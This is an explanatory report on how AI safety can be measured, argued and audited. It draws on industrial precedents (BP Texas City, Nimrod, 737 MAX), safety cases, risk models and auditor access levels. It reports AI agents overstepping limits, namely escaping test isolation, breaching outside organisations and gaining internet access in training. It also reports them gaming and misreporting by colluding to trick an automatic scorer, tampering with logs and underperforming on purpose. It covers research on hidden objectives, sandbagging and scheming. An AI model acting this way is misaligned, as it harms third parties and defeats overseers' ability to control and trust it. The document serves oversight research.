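| Refinery | Share of equipment inspections completed on time | Number of times liquid rose above the safe level |
| Hospital | Share of heart attack patients given aspirin on arrival | Deaths within 30 days |
| AI developer | Share of known safeguard weaknesses fixed by the deadline | Number of times a model left its test environment |

At the end of 2004, staff at BP's Texas City site had completed only 33% of the actions arising from earlier investigations of process safety incidents. This leading indicator was clearly bad, and BP could have taken it as a warning while there was still time to act, but gave it little weight in deciding what to reward managers for. Three people died at the site in 2004, and BP still increased performance bonuses there.

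People can make leading indicators look good without doing the work. An inspection, for example, counts as complete when somebody ticks the box. Lagging indicators are harder to fake where the harm is visible, but staff can fail to report a near-miss. A safety plan for Texas City, dated eight days before the explosion, warned that the site was not reporting all incidents "in fear of consequences". Three of eight earlier incidents involving the tower's venting system appeared in no BP database.

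Process and outcome measures can check each other. If nearly all inspections are complete but leaks keep increasing, either the inspections are poor or they cover the wrong equipment. BP combined such data from different refineries as it passed them up to senior managers, until the figures for each site were no longer visible. The combined figures hid a dangerous plant, just as an average can hide an extreme value.

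### Certificates and symbolic adoption

ISO 9001 is an international standard for managing quality. A certified company keeps documented procedures, audits itself and corrects faults, and an outside auditor checks that it does so. The standard is not specifically about safety, but one might expect a company that controls its work more carefully to have fewer accidents.

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) tested this with a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Companies that adopted the standard were much more likely to survive than similar companies that did not, and the survivors grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. Matching makes the groups similar in recorded features such as industry and size, but it can't rule out that better managers were more likely to seek a certificate. Even the small fall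 in injuries may therefore not be due to the standard.

An average over all certified companies also combines those that change how they work with those that get the certificate and carry on much as before, a practice researchers call *symbolic adoption*. *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (Aravind and Christmann, 2011) compared these groups for ISO 14001, a similar standard for environmental management. Among certified facilities, those that had implemented the standard thoroughly had better environmental performance than those that had implemented it poorly.

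A standard without outside checks can do even worse. American chemical manufacturers set up the Responsible Care programme after the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India. Members promised to follow codes of good practice, but in its early years the programme had no outside audits or real penalties. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members improved their environmental performance more slowly than other companies in the industry. Perhaps the programme attracted companies that cared more about improving their reputation than their environmental performance. Most AI safety frameworks have so far been closer to Responsible Care in those years than to an audited standard, since each company writes its own and largely decides whether it has complied.

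### Aviation software

Aviation regulators rely on process for software because, as Butler and Finelli showed, no practical amount of testing can demonstrate that software meets the required failure rates. The main standard is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011. It sorts software into five levels by the worst effect a failure could have, from level A (catastrophic) to level E (no effect on safety).

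Higher levels require more of the developer. Level A has 71 objectives, and someone other than the author must check that 30 of them are met. Developers have to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. They also have to show that every condition in a decision affects the outcome. For example, if a program acts only when both X and Y are true, they need one test with both true, one with only X false, and one with only Y false. An auditor can inspect all of this without anyone claiming to know the probability of failure.

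Airliner flight software has a very good safety record. Investigators have rarely, if ever, traced a fatal crash to software that failed to do what its requirements specified. But we can't tell how much DO-178C and its predecessors contributed to this record, because all such software goes through much the same process and there is no comparison group. Backup systems, trained pilots and thorough accident investigations may also account for some of it.

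The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, show a limit of this approach. Software on the aircraft pushed the nose down because of faulty readings from a single sensor. The software met its requirements, but the requirements were unsafe. An AI developer may be more prone to this mistake because it can't write complete requirements for a general-purpose model.

### When process checks work

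Process checks seem to work best when they measure something close to the hazard. The heart attack measures predicted survival better than the others, and one of them, giving aspirin, acts directly on the blood clot that is damaging the heart. One of the pneumonia measures was whether staff had assessed the patient's vaccination status, which is unlikely to help someone who already has pneumonia. At Texas City, checking the liquid level would have been a better measure of the danger than checking whether a procedure existed. The equivalent for an AI company is to test whether an agent can reach the internet from a sealed environment, instead of reading the policy that forbids it.

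Inspecting the work itself also helps. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) studied workplaces that California's safety regulator had randomly selected for inspection. Compared with similar eligible workplaces that it did not select, injuries fell by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. This is stronger evidence than the ISO 9001 study because the inspections were randomly assigned and the effect on costs was much clearer. The inspectors also visited the sites to look for hazards and could impose fines.

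Those fines may matter as much as the visit. Christmann and Taylor (2006) surveyed certified companies in China and found that they implemented standards more thoroughly when their customers monitored them and were likely to punish failures. But penalties can backfire if they fall on people who report problems. Workers at Texas City hid incidents because they expected blame, and punishing reports would leave a company with good figures and little idea of its risks. Penalties for failing to fix a known problem are less likely to make people hide problems than penalties for having one.

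Brundage and colleagues list preventing AI audits from becoming "a checkbox exercise" among the most urgent challenges, and they want auditors to choose their own criteria instead of only confirming the ones a company prefers. The hospital and refinery evidence suggests they are right to worry, since both industries had regular audits.

### The 2026 grades and the incidents that followed

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 grades for AI companies offer a crude test of whether process predicts outcomes. The top two companies both disclosed serious incidents soon afterwards. Anthropic, which received a C+, announced on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026), the breaches dated back to April,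 and a malicious software package from one model ran on 15 systems. OpenAI, which received a C, found that its agents had probably carried out a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and outside investigators later examined the attack.

The graders received their evidence on 3 June, before the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's announcement, so they could not have known about either. This makes the comparison a fairer test of prediction, which the grades appear at first sight to have failed.

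The grades were a better guide to these incidents than the ranking suggests. A C+ is not a high mark, and both companies got a D+ in the existential safety domain, which includes the indicator closest to these incidents, on how a company monitors and controls its models internally. Someone who read the domain grades would have expected trouble with controlling models. But they would have expected even more trouble at Meta, which got an F, and the incidents don't support that part of the ranking.

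Google and Meta are harder to assess. The Future of Life Institute reports that Google, like OpenAI, faces lawsuits claiming that its chatbot encouraged users to harm themselves before their suicides. Plaintiffs made those cases public, so the cases are little evidence of how openly Google discloses its own failures. If Meta has disclosed fewer break-ins than Anthropic, Meta may have better controls, models that are less capable of breaking in, or staff who haven't checked.

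One reason these incidents can't settle whether the grades are any good is that they involve only four companies. Four companies can be ranked in 24 ways, so even if grades and safety were unrelated, there would be a 1 in 24 chance that the two rankings matched perfectly. A single surprising incident can also rearrange the whole list.

Companies also differ in what their models can do. Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown weaknesses in software, including in almost every major operating system and browser, according to the institute. A model that can't find such weaknesses is much less likely to break into another company, however badly its developer supervises it. Both sets of break-ins happened during tests of hacking ability. OpenAI came first in risk assessment partly because it runs a broader set of evaluations, but each evaluation of a capable agent gives it another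 opportunity to escape. A company that skips these tests gets no credit for them but avoids this risk, at least until customers discover what the model can do.

Finally, companies that look for incidents and report them appear worse. Suppose two companies differ as follows:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happened | 10 | 30 |
| Share that staff noticed | 80% | 20% |
| Share of noticed incidents disclosed | 75% | 50% |
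| Incidents the public hears about | 6 | 3 |

In a hypothetical example, Company B has three times as many incidents as Company A but appears twice as safe because it reports a smaller share of them. The unreported near-misses at Texas City show that this effect occurs in practice.

These explanations are not evidence for the grades, because a defender could give them even if the grades were worthless. Defenders would probably also be less keen on them if Anthropic and OpenAI had had an uneventful summer.

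### What a real test would need

A proper test would start with a common definition of an incident and a duty to report every one, including near-misses. Researchers would also need to know each company's exposure, such as how capable its agents were and how many hours they ran with internet access. To estimate how many incidents go unnoticed, an auditor could plant harmless ones and count how many the staff find. If the staff find eight of ten planted break-ins and have recorded four real ones, about five real ones probably happened.

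To test whether the grades predict safety outcomes, they would have to be assigned before those outcomes and leave out past incidents. The institute's newest indicators include one on major safety incidents and how companies responded to them. That is sensible for grading, but comparing the overall grade with the same incidents would be partly circular, because they already count toward the grade.

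Then somebody would have to wait. Suppose well-graded companies have one serious incident a year on average and badly graded ones have two, and that incidents happen independently. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need this many years of data from companies in each group:

7.84 × (1 + 2) / (2 − 1)² ≈ 24 company-years

With four companies in each group, that takes six years. If good process reduces the rate by only a fifth, from 1 to 0.8, the requirement rises to about 350 company-years. Even that would be a larger effect than California's inspections had on injury rates. If near-misses are ten times as common as serious incidents and fall by the same fifth, measuring them instead would take about 35 company-years.

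Comparing projects within companies would be faster still, because one developer may run hundreds of agent evaluations a year. Auditors could closely inspect a random sample of these and compare how often agents escape their test environments with and without inspection. Random selection would keep differences in capability and candour from distorting the results, as they do in comparisons between companies. The comparison would show whether inspection prevents escapes at that developer, but not whether a company graded B is safer than one graded D.

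## How can safety be argued for when it cannot be measured directly?

A developer deciding this month whether to release a model can't wait six years for incident data. It can write a safety case, arguing from the evidence it already has that the release is safe enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and companies now also write them for offshore platforms, military aircraft and cars.

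Regulators who rely on safety cases set a goal and leave the company to show that it has met the goal, instead of listing the tests it must pass. This is attractive for AI because nobody knows which tests would be enough. It also lets the company choose its own argument, which is the starting point for much of the criticism of safety cases.

### A small safety case

A safety case begins with a *top claim* about one system in one use. The author supports the top claim with sub-claims that would together make it true, and gives evidence for each. The *argument* explains why the evidence supports the sub-claims and why the sub-claims are enough. The author should also state when the case *lapses*, meaning that readers should stop relying on it.

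Suppose a company wants to offer a chat model to the public for six months, and its staff worry about biological weapons. Their top claim is that the model will not give novices material help in making a dangerous biological agent. They define help as material if it raises a novice's chance of completing the hardest laboratory steps by five percentage points or more.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | The case lapses if |
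|---|---|---|
| The company knows which steps defeat novices | Interviews with biologists, records of past attempts | A new technique makes one of those steps easy |
| The model gives little help with those steps | A score of 22% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | A new prompt or tool raises the score |
| The tests drew out all the ability the model has | Specialists' attempts to raise the score | The model turns out to have underperformed on purpose |
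| Customers get the version that the company tested | Release records, security checks | The company updates the model, or a thief copies it |

The benchmark result is one piece of evidence in the second row. A model that scores far below experts could still help novices, just as a tutor doesn't have to be an expert to help a beginner. Suppose professional biologists score 40% on the same test. The company might argue that a model so far below them can't be of much use, but novices may score only 5%. The case depends most on the assumption that a low score on written questions means little help in the laboratory, and more benchmark scores of the same kind would not support that assumption.

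A trial with people would test whether the model materially helps novices. The company could ask 200 novices to attempt harmless versions of the hard steps, half of them with the model. If 5 out of 100 succeeded with it and 4 out of 100 without it, the difference would be one percentage point, but the 95% interval would run from about −5 to +7, so the trial wouldn't rule out material help. At the same success rates, the company would need a little over 400 novices in total to bring the upper end below five.

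The evidence also depends on the model having performed as well as it could. If it detected the test and deliberately underperformed, the company could learn nothing from the low score about the help the model gives real users.

Feakins and colleagues complain that some published AI safety cases leave out the argument. In a template for a case about hacking, the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no explanation of why the evidence is enough. In the biology example, this would mean writing "22%" under "gives little help" without explaining why that is enough. A reviewer could then dispute only the number, which is probably correct.

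Deciding when a safety case should lapse also takes some thought, because a system with persistent memory can change without a new release. Kasneci and Kasneci therefore recommend that safety cases include measurements taken over time in realistic work.

### Too weak to do harm, or trustworthy enough not to

The biology case is an *inability argument*. Joshua Clymer and colleagues use this term in *Safety Cases* (2024) for the claim that AI systems could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. A *trustworthiness argument* is the claim that AI systems will behave well even though they could do substantial harm.

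Developers prefer inability arguments while they can still make them, because whether a model can do something is a fairly definite question, and evaluators can investigate it without working out what the model is inclined to do. But these arguments stop holding as models improve. They already fail in hacking for the strongest models, which have broken into real companies during tests. A developer can still argue that such a model lacks some other dangerous ability, but each field needs its own argument, and each new model may invalidate one.

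A trustworthiness argument needs evidence about a model's behaviour in situations nobody has observed. A real attempt to gather some is under way at OpenAI, where Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, is examining whether models could secretly work against their developer. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims it will assess:

- Training did not reward subversion.
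- Demanding tests do not bring subversion out.
- Models have not attempted it during use inside the company.
- Staff could detect the reasoning behind it.

The claim about good behaviour inside the company depends heavily on the claim about detection, because a clean record is weak evidence if staff could not have detected subversion. The claim about demanding tests has a different weakness, since a model may recognise that it is being tested. The claim about training partly makes up for this, because Apollo can check it by reading training records as well as by watching the model.

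Even successful training leaves some risk. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo in which a training method reduced *scheming*, the covert pursuit of a model's own aims, from over 10% of cases to under 1%. If a rate just under 1% carried over to real use, an agent that met 1,000 similar situations would still scheme in about ten of them. Safety engineers call the risk that remains after such measures *residual risk*, and they expect a named person, the risk owner, either to accept it or to pay for more protection.

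### What developers have written so far

In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) recommended safety cases for both companies' own rules and regulation, but warned that much still had to happen before they could substantially inform decisions. That year, Anthropic published sketches of what safety cases might look like. It thought a full case could run to hundreds of pages and that proving mathematically that a real AI system is safe was probably impossible. It still wanted a clear argument that others could check, ideally one that put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

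In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot *risk report*, which examined whether its models, mainly Claude Opus 4, might sabotage its work in ways that later contributed to a catastrophe. The company judged this risk very low but not completely negligible. METR, an outside reviewer, agreed with the overall conclusion but disputed some of the reasoning. This kind of review is useful because the argument for the next model's safety may depend on a step that the reviewer found weak, even if the conclusion was right this time. But "very low" is hard to compare with any limit on acceptable risk, and readers may take it to mean quite different things.

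OpenAI turned to safety cases after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. After the attack, it held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company wanted more evidence that the model would behave as intended before going ahead.

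OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run. Ideally, these would be full safety cases. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" because each new level of AI ability brings complications that aviation and nuclear engineers don't face.

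Most of the proposal consists of practical safeguards. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes several of them:

- Developers clean the training data and penalise models that exploit loopholes in a task.
- Automatic graders don't see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to disguise it.
- Developers track how often the model recognises tests, and set levels at which this blocks progress.
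- Records of what agents did go into storage that nobody can alter.

IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, says the proposal would also have several senior managers review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, by contrast, an internal safety group makes recommendations, the leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result. Giving each reviewer a veto makes it harder to overrule the one person who has spotted a problem, but it helps less if all the reviewers miss the same problem, which can easily happen when they read the same document and work for the same company.

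The managers in charge of a run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. This gives managers who want to finish the run a reason to care about the case. It may also give them a reason to write a persuasive one, so the effect depends largely on whether the company rewards them for finding problems or for getting approval.

To turn a list of safeguards into a safety case, someone has to argue that together they make the run safe enough, and say what "enough" means. One of the main complaints of Feakins and colleagues was that AI researchers wrote safety cases mostly about release. They argue that aircraft engines are safe because of engineers' decisions throughout the design, and that a test flight without a crash is only a small part of the evidence. OpenAI's proposal addresses this complaint by asking for the argument during training, when a developer can still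 easily change the model. But the September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and leave out use inside or outside the company.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) described a longer, three-stage chain of protections. During research, the company relies mainly on keeping models in sealed environments. When staff begin to use a model, it adds alignment tests and close monitoring. At public release, it must also guard against large-scale misuse. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that environments for training frontier models no longer connect to the live internet, and that a central control can stop a model's further output within 35 seconds. But once staff use a model, they may give it access to the internet, the company's code and its internal messages, so isolation protects much less and the company depends more on the model's own behaviour.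 OpenAI accepts that its new safety case process slows releases.

The same account describes a lapse on 20 September, when a model in training found a fault in the network settings and gained limited access to the internet. Any safety case for that run would presumably have claimed that the model could not do this. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Stopping is the right response when one claim in a safety case proves false, because nobody knows at first how much of the remaining argument depended on it.

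By the end of November, OpenAI wanted common limits for the whole industry. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that under the proposal, developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and that the first threshold would concern whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. One reason OpenAI gave for common standards was that its September pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage.

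### Putting numbers on an argument

The table for the biology case contains no probabilities. A *risk model* adds them by splitting a harm into steps and estimating how likely each step is, given that the earlier ones have happened. Where there is no good data, analysts ask experts. In the Delphi method, a common procedure, each expert answers alone and gives a best estimate with a range. The experts then see each other's anonymous answers and reasons, and may revise their own. This prevents the most confident expert from deciding the result, but it can't supply knowledge that none of the experts has.

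Suppose a panel considers one year of the chat model's use and agrees on these estimates:

| Step | Best estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| A capable novice group seriously tries to make an agent and asks the model for help | 10% | 3.3% to 30% |
| The group gets past the safeguards | 20% | 6.7% to 60% |
| The model's help turns failure into success | 5% | 1.7% to 15% |

Multiplying the best estimates gives

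0.10 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 0.1% a year

Each range goes from a third of the best estimate to three times it, so the top is nine times the bottom. The range for the product depends on whether the errors are correlated. If the panel was too optimistic about all three steps, for instance because the experts share a blind spot, the product could be 27 times the best estimate, or 2.7%. If the panel was too pessimistic about all three by the same factor, the product could be 27 times lower than the best estimate. The top of the product's range would then be 729 times the bottom.

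Independent errors partly cancel. On a logarithmic scale, the three errors together are √3 times as large as one of them, so the factor of 3 grows to 3 raised to the power √3, or about 6.7. The 90% range becomes roughly 0.015% to 0.67%, and its top is 45 times its bottom. That is still much wider than the range for any single step.

Multiplying the best estimates can also understate the average risk. If the uncertainty is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, high values raise the average more than low values lower it, and the average risk in this example is about 0.2%, double the product of the best estimates. A regulator calculating expected deaths should use the average.

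Test results then change the estimates. Suppose the experts' 20% estimate for getting past the safeguards comes from a one-in-three chance that the safeguards are weak, so that half of all determined groups get through, and a two-in-three chance that they are strong, so that only 5% do. Five independent teams of testers try to get through and all fail. The chance of that is 3% if the safeguards are weak and 77% if they are strong. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the safeguards are weak falls from 33% to 2%. The estimate for getting past them therefore falls from 20% to about 6%, and the overall risk falls from 0.1% to 0.03%.

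Five tests lowered the estimate for that step a lot because the experts had allowed only two possibilities. For the same reason, further clean tests could never bring it below 5%. The calculation also assumes that the testers are as skilled and persistent as real attackers. The tests don't change the estimates for the other two steps, so the company needs other evidence for those, such as the trial with novices.

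*Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, shows how much weight experts may give a benchmark. The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year. The median estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, and fell to 0.4% if strong safeguards were also in place. These estimates are opinions about what a test result would mean, and nobody has observed enough such epidemics to check them.

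Experts can disagree enormously even when they use the same steps. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith published a six-step model of how AI systems might permanently take power from humanity by 2070:

| Step | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans and acts strategically at a high level | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
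| Safe versions are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones | 40% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that cause great damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has lost power permanently | 40% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%, which Carlsmith later raised to more than 10%. The reviewers he invited gave their own estimates, which ranged from below 0.001% to above 75%. Estimates can differ this much without extreme opinions on each step. Giving every step 95% yields 74%, while giving every step 15% yields about 0.001%.

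The answers are so far apart that their average is of little use to a decision-maker. The model is more useful for finding out where people disagree. If two reviewers differ mostly on whether safe systems are harder to build, they can at least look for evidence about that. Splitting a harm into steps can also make the estimated total probability too low, because experts may forget that each step's probability should assume the earlier steps have happened, or they may overlook other routes to the same harm.

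AI companies are mostly not yet at the stage where such numbers would guide a decision. A company would first need to state how much risk it accepts and set a required level of protection for each danger signal. For example, if a model passes a certain test, its safeguards must stop a certain share of attacks. Stelling and colleagues argue that a risk model should justify each pairing of signal and protection. They found that all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining the risk they would tolerate.

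Setting that limit is difficult when the harm is human extinction. Engineers usually calculate risk by multiplying probability by severity, but Feakins and colleagues point out that severity here seems infinite, which makes any probability above zero unacceptable. They suggest the British rule that a company must reduce risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. This only partly solves the problem, because the company must still put a finite value on the harm to decide what a reduction is worth.

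### Looking for reasons to say yes

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects to asking people to show that a system is safe. She argues that they will look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. She wants engineers to look instead for ways the system could cause an accident. In the biology case, an author who already has the 22% score may see little need to check how well novices do on the same test.

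The worst known example involved a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The most likely cause was escaped fuel touching a hot pipe. BAE Systems, the company responsible for the design, had helped the Ministry of Defence draw up a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005.

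Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, was scathing about the Nimrod's safety case in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). People assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and they treated the safety case as a matter of documenting this. BAE Systems handed over the work with more than 40% of the hazards still open and more than 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to its customer. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful job would have revealed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. The safety case also did some harm because it gave everyone a reason to stop looking for hazards.

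Safety engineers call this "paper safety". Feakins and colleagues accept that it happens, and blame safety cases written after the developer has made all the important decisions. They advise staff to keep a log of hazards from the beginning and record what they did about each, so that the argument develops from that work. This is sensible, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because BAE Systems also had a list of hazards.

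Some AI researchers have similar doubts. Feakins and colleagues report that Ryan Greenblatt thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. But evidence alone doesn't determine whether a model should be released. A company that releases one after a series of tests has relied on some argument that the results justify the release, and nobody can check that argument unless someone writes it down.

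The usual reply to Leveson is to have someone else attack the safety case. Formal independence isn't enough, however. The Nimrod project had an outside adviser, QinetiQ, which approved the work without checking it properly. The challenger also needs time, access and a reason to find faults. Apollo's work at OpenAI looks more promising in one respect, because OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

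Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" and making them much shorter, so that authors would think about danger rather than reassurance. Feakins and colleagues note that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases. They therefore criticise *Safety Cases* for suggesting that reviewers read a risk case alongside the safety case, when its inventors meant it as a replacement. That history doesn't seem a strong reason to avoid using both. If one team argues that a model is safe and another uses the same evidence to argue that it isn't, the decision-maker will at least hear what the first team left out.

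Authors can also do some of this work themselves by listing *defeaters*, specific reasons why a claim might be false even though the evidence for it is sound. For example, "novices score far below the model" is a defeater for the claim that a 22% score means the model offers little help. The author has to find evidence against each defeater or mark it as unresolved. This makes it harder to ignore an inconvenient possibility, but authors can't list defeaters they haven't thought of.

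Finally, authors can state how confident they are in each claim. Suppose the biology team is 95% sure of each of its four sub-claims. It should then be only about 81% sure that all four are true if their errors are independent, and at least 80% sure even if they are not. To guarantee 95% confidence in the whole set, the team would need almost 99% confidence in each sub-claim. Few people would be that confident that the tests drew out all the model's ability, because it is hard to tell whether a model recognised a test. A company that writes the figure down can see that another benchmark score would barely help, and that it should spend the money on finding out whether the model held back.

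## What can outside evaluators learn inside a company?

A developer who suspects a model underperformed on a test can look for clues in the training records, but outsiders usually can't. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators had only the same access as ordinary customers at the end of 2025. OpenAI, however, had let selected groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began to let a few evaluators work in their offices with internal systems.

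### What access adds to a score

Suppose a company publishes the score of 22% on laboratory troubleshooting from the biology example. An evaluator who repeats the test through the public interface will probably get about 22% too. Someone inside the company could learn much more about what the number means:

| Access | What it might reveal |
|---|---|
| Checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training | An earlier copy scored 35%, so the final one may be holding back |
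| A version without safeguards | The model knows more of the answers but refuses to give them |
| Training data | Some of the test questions were in it |
| Decision records | Managers approved the launch before they had the result |
| Staff interviews | A second test went worse, and nobody reported it |

Each of these clues could have an innocent explanation. The drop from 35% to 22% might mean that later training made the model worse at biology. To check, the evaluator could briefly train a copy of the model on a few correct answers. A few answers can't teach much biology, so if the score jumps back to 35%, the model probably had the knowledge all along.

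Records and interviews also help an evaluator decide how much to trust everything else. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to find out who wrote each document and what incentives its writers had. If the author of a risk report gets a bonus for launching on time, an auditor has reason to compare more of the report with the raw test results.

Evaluators with *black-box* access can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. Those with *white-box* access can also examine the model's weights and activations. *Gray-box* access is somewhere in between.

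### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor is in the conclusions of an audit. They do not measure how safe the company is, so an auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | Three weeks of tests found no sign of reliable help with new cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice |
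| AAL-2, moderate | Months; gray-box access, decision records, interviews across departments | The company's own tests gave the same results when repeated, and staff followed the release procedure | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; secret training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, the right to examine anything | The company has done no secret training above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
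| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections, checks on the hardware | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it has tried to cheat | Tricks that nobody has thought of |

The levels differ most clearly in how an auditor would deal with a training run the company wants to hide. At AAL-1, the auditor largely has to take the company's word that there was no such run. An AAL-2 auditor sees records of how the company used its chips, but the company could leave some chips out of them.

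AAL-3 adds *compute accounting*, checking that the recorded uses of the hardware add up to its total capacity. For example, 100,000 chips provide 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If training, customer use and idle time account for 70 million of them, the auditor would want to know how the other 2 million were used, since they would be enough to run 10,000 chips for more than eight days. This works only if the auditor can trust the logs and the number of chips, so AAL-4 adds hardware tests and tamper-evident records.

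In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 was achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-year, given some investment. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments started soon. Compute accounting is technically difficult. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had tried software that protects both the company's secrets and the evaluator's tests, but only on small, non-production systems. AAL-3 also faces organisational obstacles, since an auditor needs the authority to examine any decision and must be paid by someone other than the audited company. AAL-4 would probably also need government involvement.

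The authors estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and that audits at the top two levels would cost several million dollars a year, though they call these figures very uncertain. Several contributors to the paper work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, organisations that would get more work if companies adopted the proposal. That is a reason to ask for evidence that deeper access finds more problems, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

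### Searching for a planted objective

One way to get such evidence is to hide a known problem in a model and see who finds it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to seek high scores by exploiting biases in its *reward model*, a program that scores replies during training.

The researchers wrote documents describing 52 fictional biases, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, and trained the model on them. They then trained it to exploit most of the biases and to avoid revealing its objective. The model also began to exploit biases it had not been trained to exploit, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits.

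Four teams then searched the model for worrying behaviour without knowing what the researchers had planted. Three of them had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the planted objective. Their methods included searching the data, trying to provoke the model into revealing the objective, and examining its activations. The fourth team could only use the model through an interface, as a customer would, and did not find the objective.

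A customer who sees a model put chocolate in a soup recipe can't easily tell where the quirk came from. Someone with the training data can search it for chocolate, find the documents about the reward model's biases, and then check whether the model exploits the other biases they describe.

Four teams are too few to show how much access helps. Even if access made no difference, there was a 1 in 4 chance that the one team to fail would be the team without access. Training data was also unusually useful in this exercise because it contained written descriptions of the biases. If a real model picked up an unwanted aim by accident, its training data might contain no such description.

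Bricken, Wang and colleagues later tried to automate the search in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025). They gave the same problem to an AI agent, which found the hidden objective in 13% of its attempts. A second agent that combined the findings of many attempts raised this to 42%. If ten independent attempts each have a 13% chance of success, at least one will succeed about 75% of the time, but it is still hard to recognise the right explanation among the wrong ones.

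Access helped less in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which tested whether auditors could detect models that underperform on purpose. One team prepared five models and trained some of them to underperform, and the other team could not reliably tell which. Black-box methods failed because the underperforming models imitated weaker models convincingly. Training on a single correct example restored their full ability, much like the check in the biology example, but it sometimes improved the honest models too. An auditor who relied on this check could therefore accuse an honest developer, although the check would still be useful for measuring what a model can do.

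### The Hugging Face investigation

An incident investigator starts with a known failure and tries to explain it. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI safety, examined internal records at OpenAI. They published their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

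The agents had been working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, in separate environments that OpenAI meant to keep isolated. But about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board, and about 700 took part in the attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents developed a cheat for the whole of ExploitGym within four hours. They then worked together for days on getting the automatic scorer to accept cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

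The investigators also concluded that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI, however, had earlier reported that they did so to steal the test solutions, according to The Decoder. Many of the messages were about challenges that seemed impossible to solve honestly, as SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports, and the attack grew out of attempts to pass these challenges by tricking the scorer.

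If the agents were only after the solutions, OpenAI could have removed their reason to break in by storing them somewhere safer. But agents trying to learn how their work is scored may have a reason to break in wherever the scoring method is hidden, even if there are no solutions to steal.

The ExploitGym score would have revealed little of this. It counts solved challenges, so an agent that fooled the scorer would have raised it. It also can't show that agents were cooperating when they should have been working alone.

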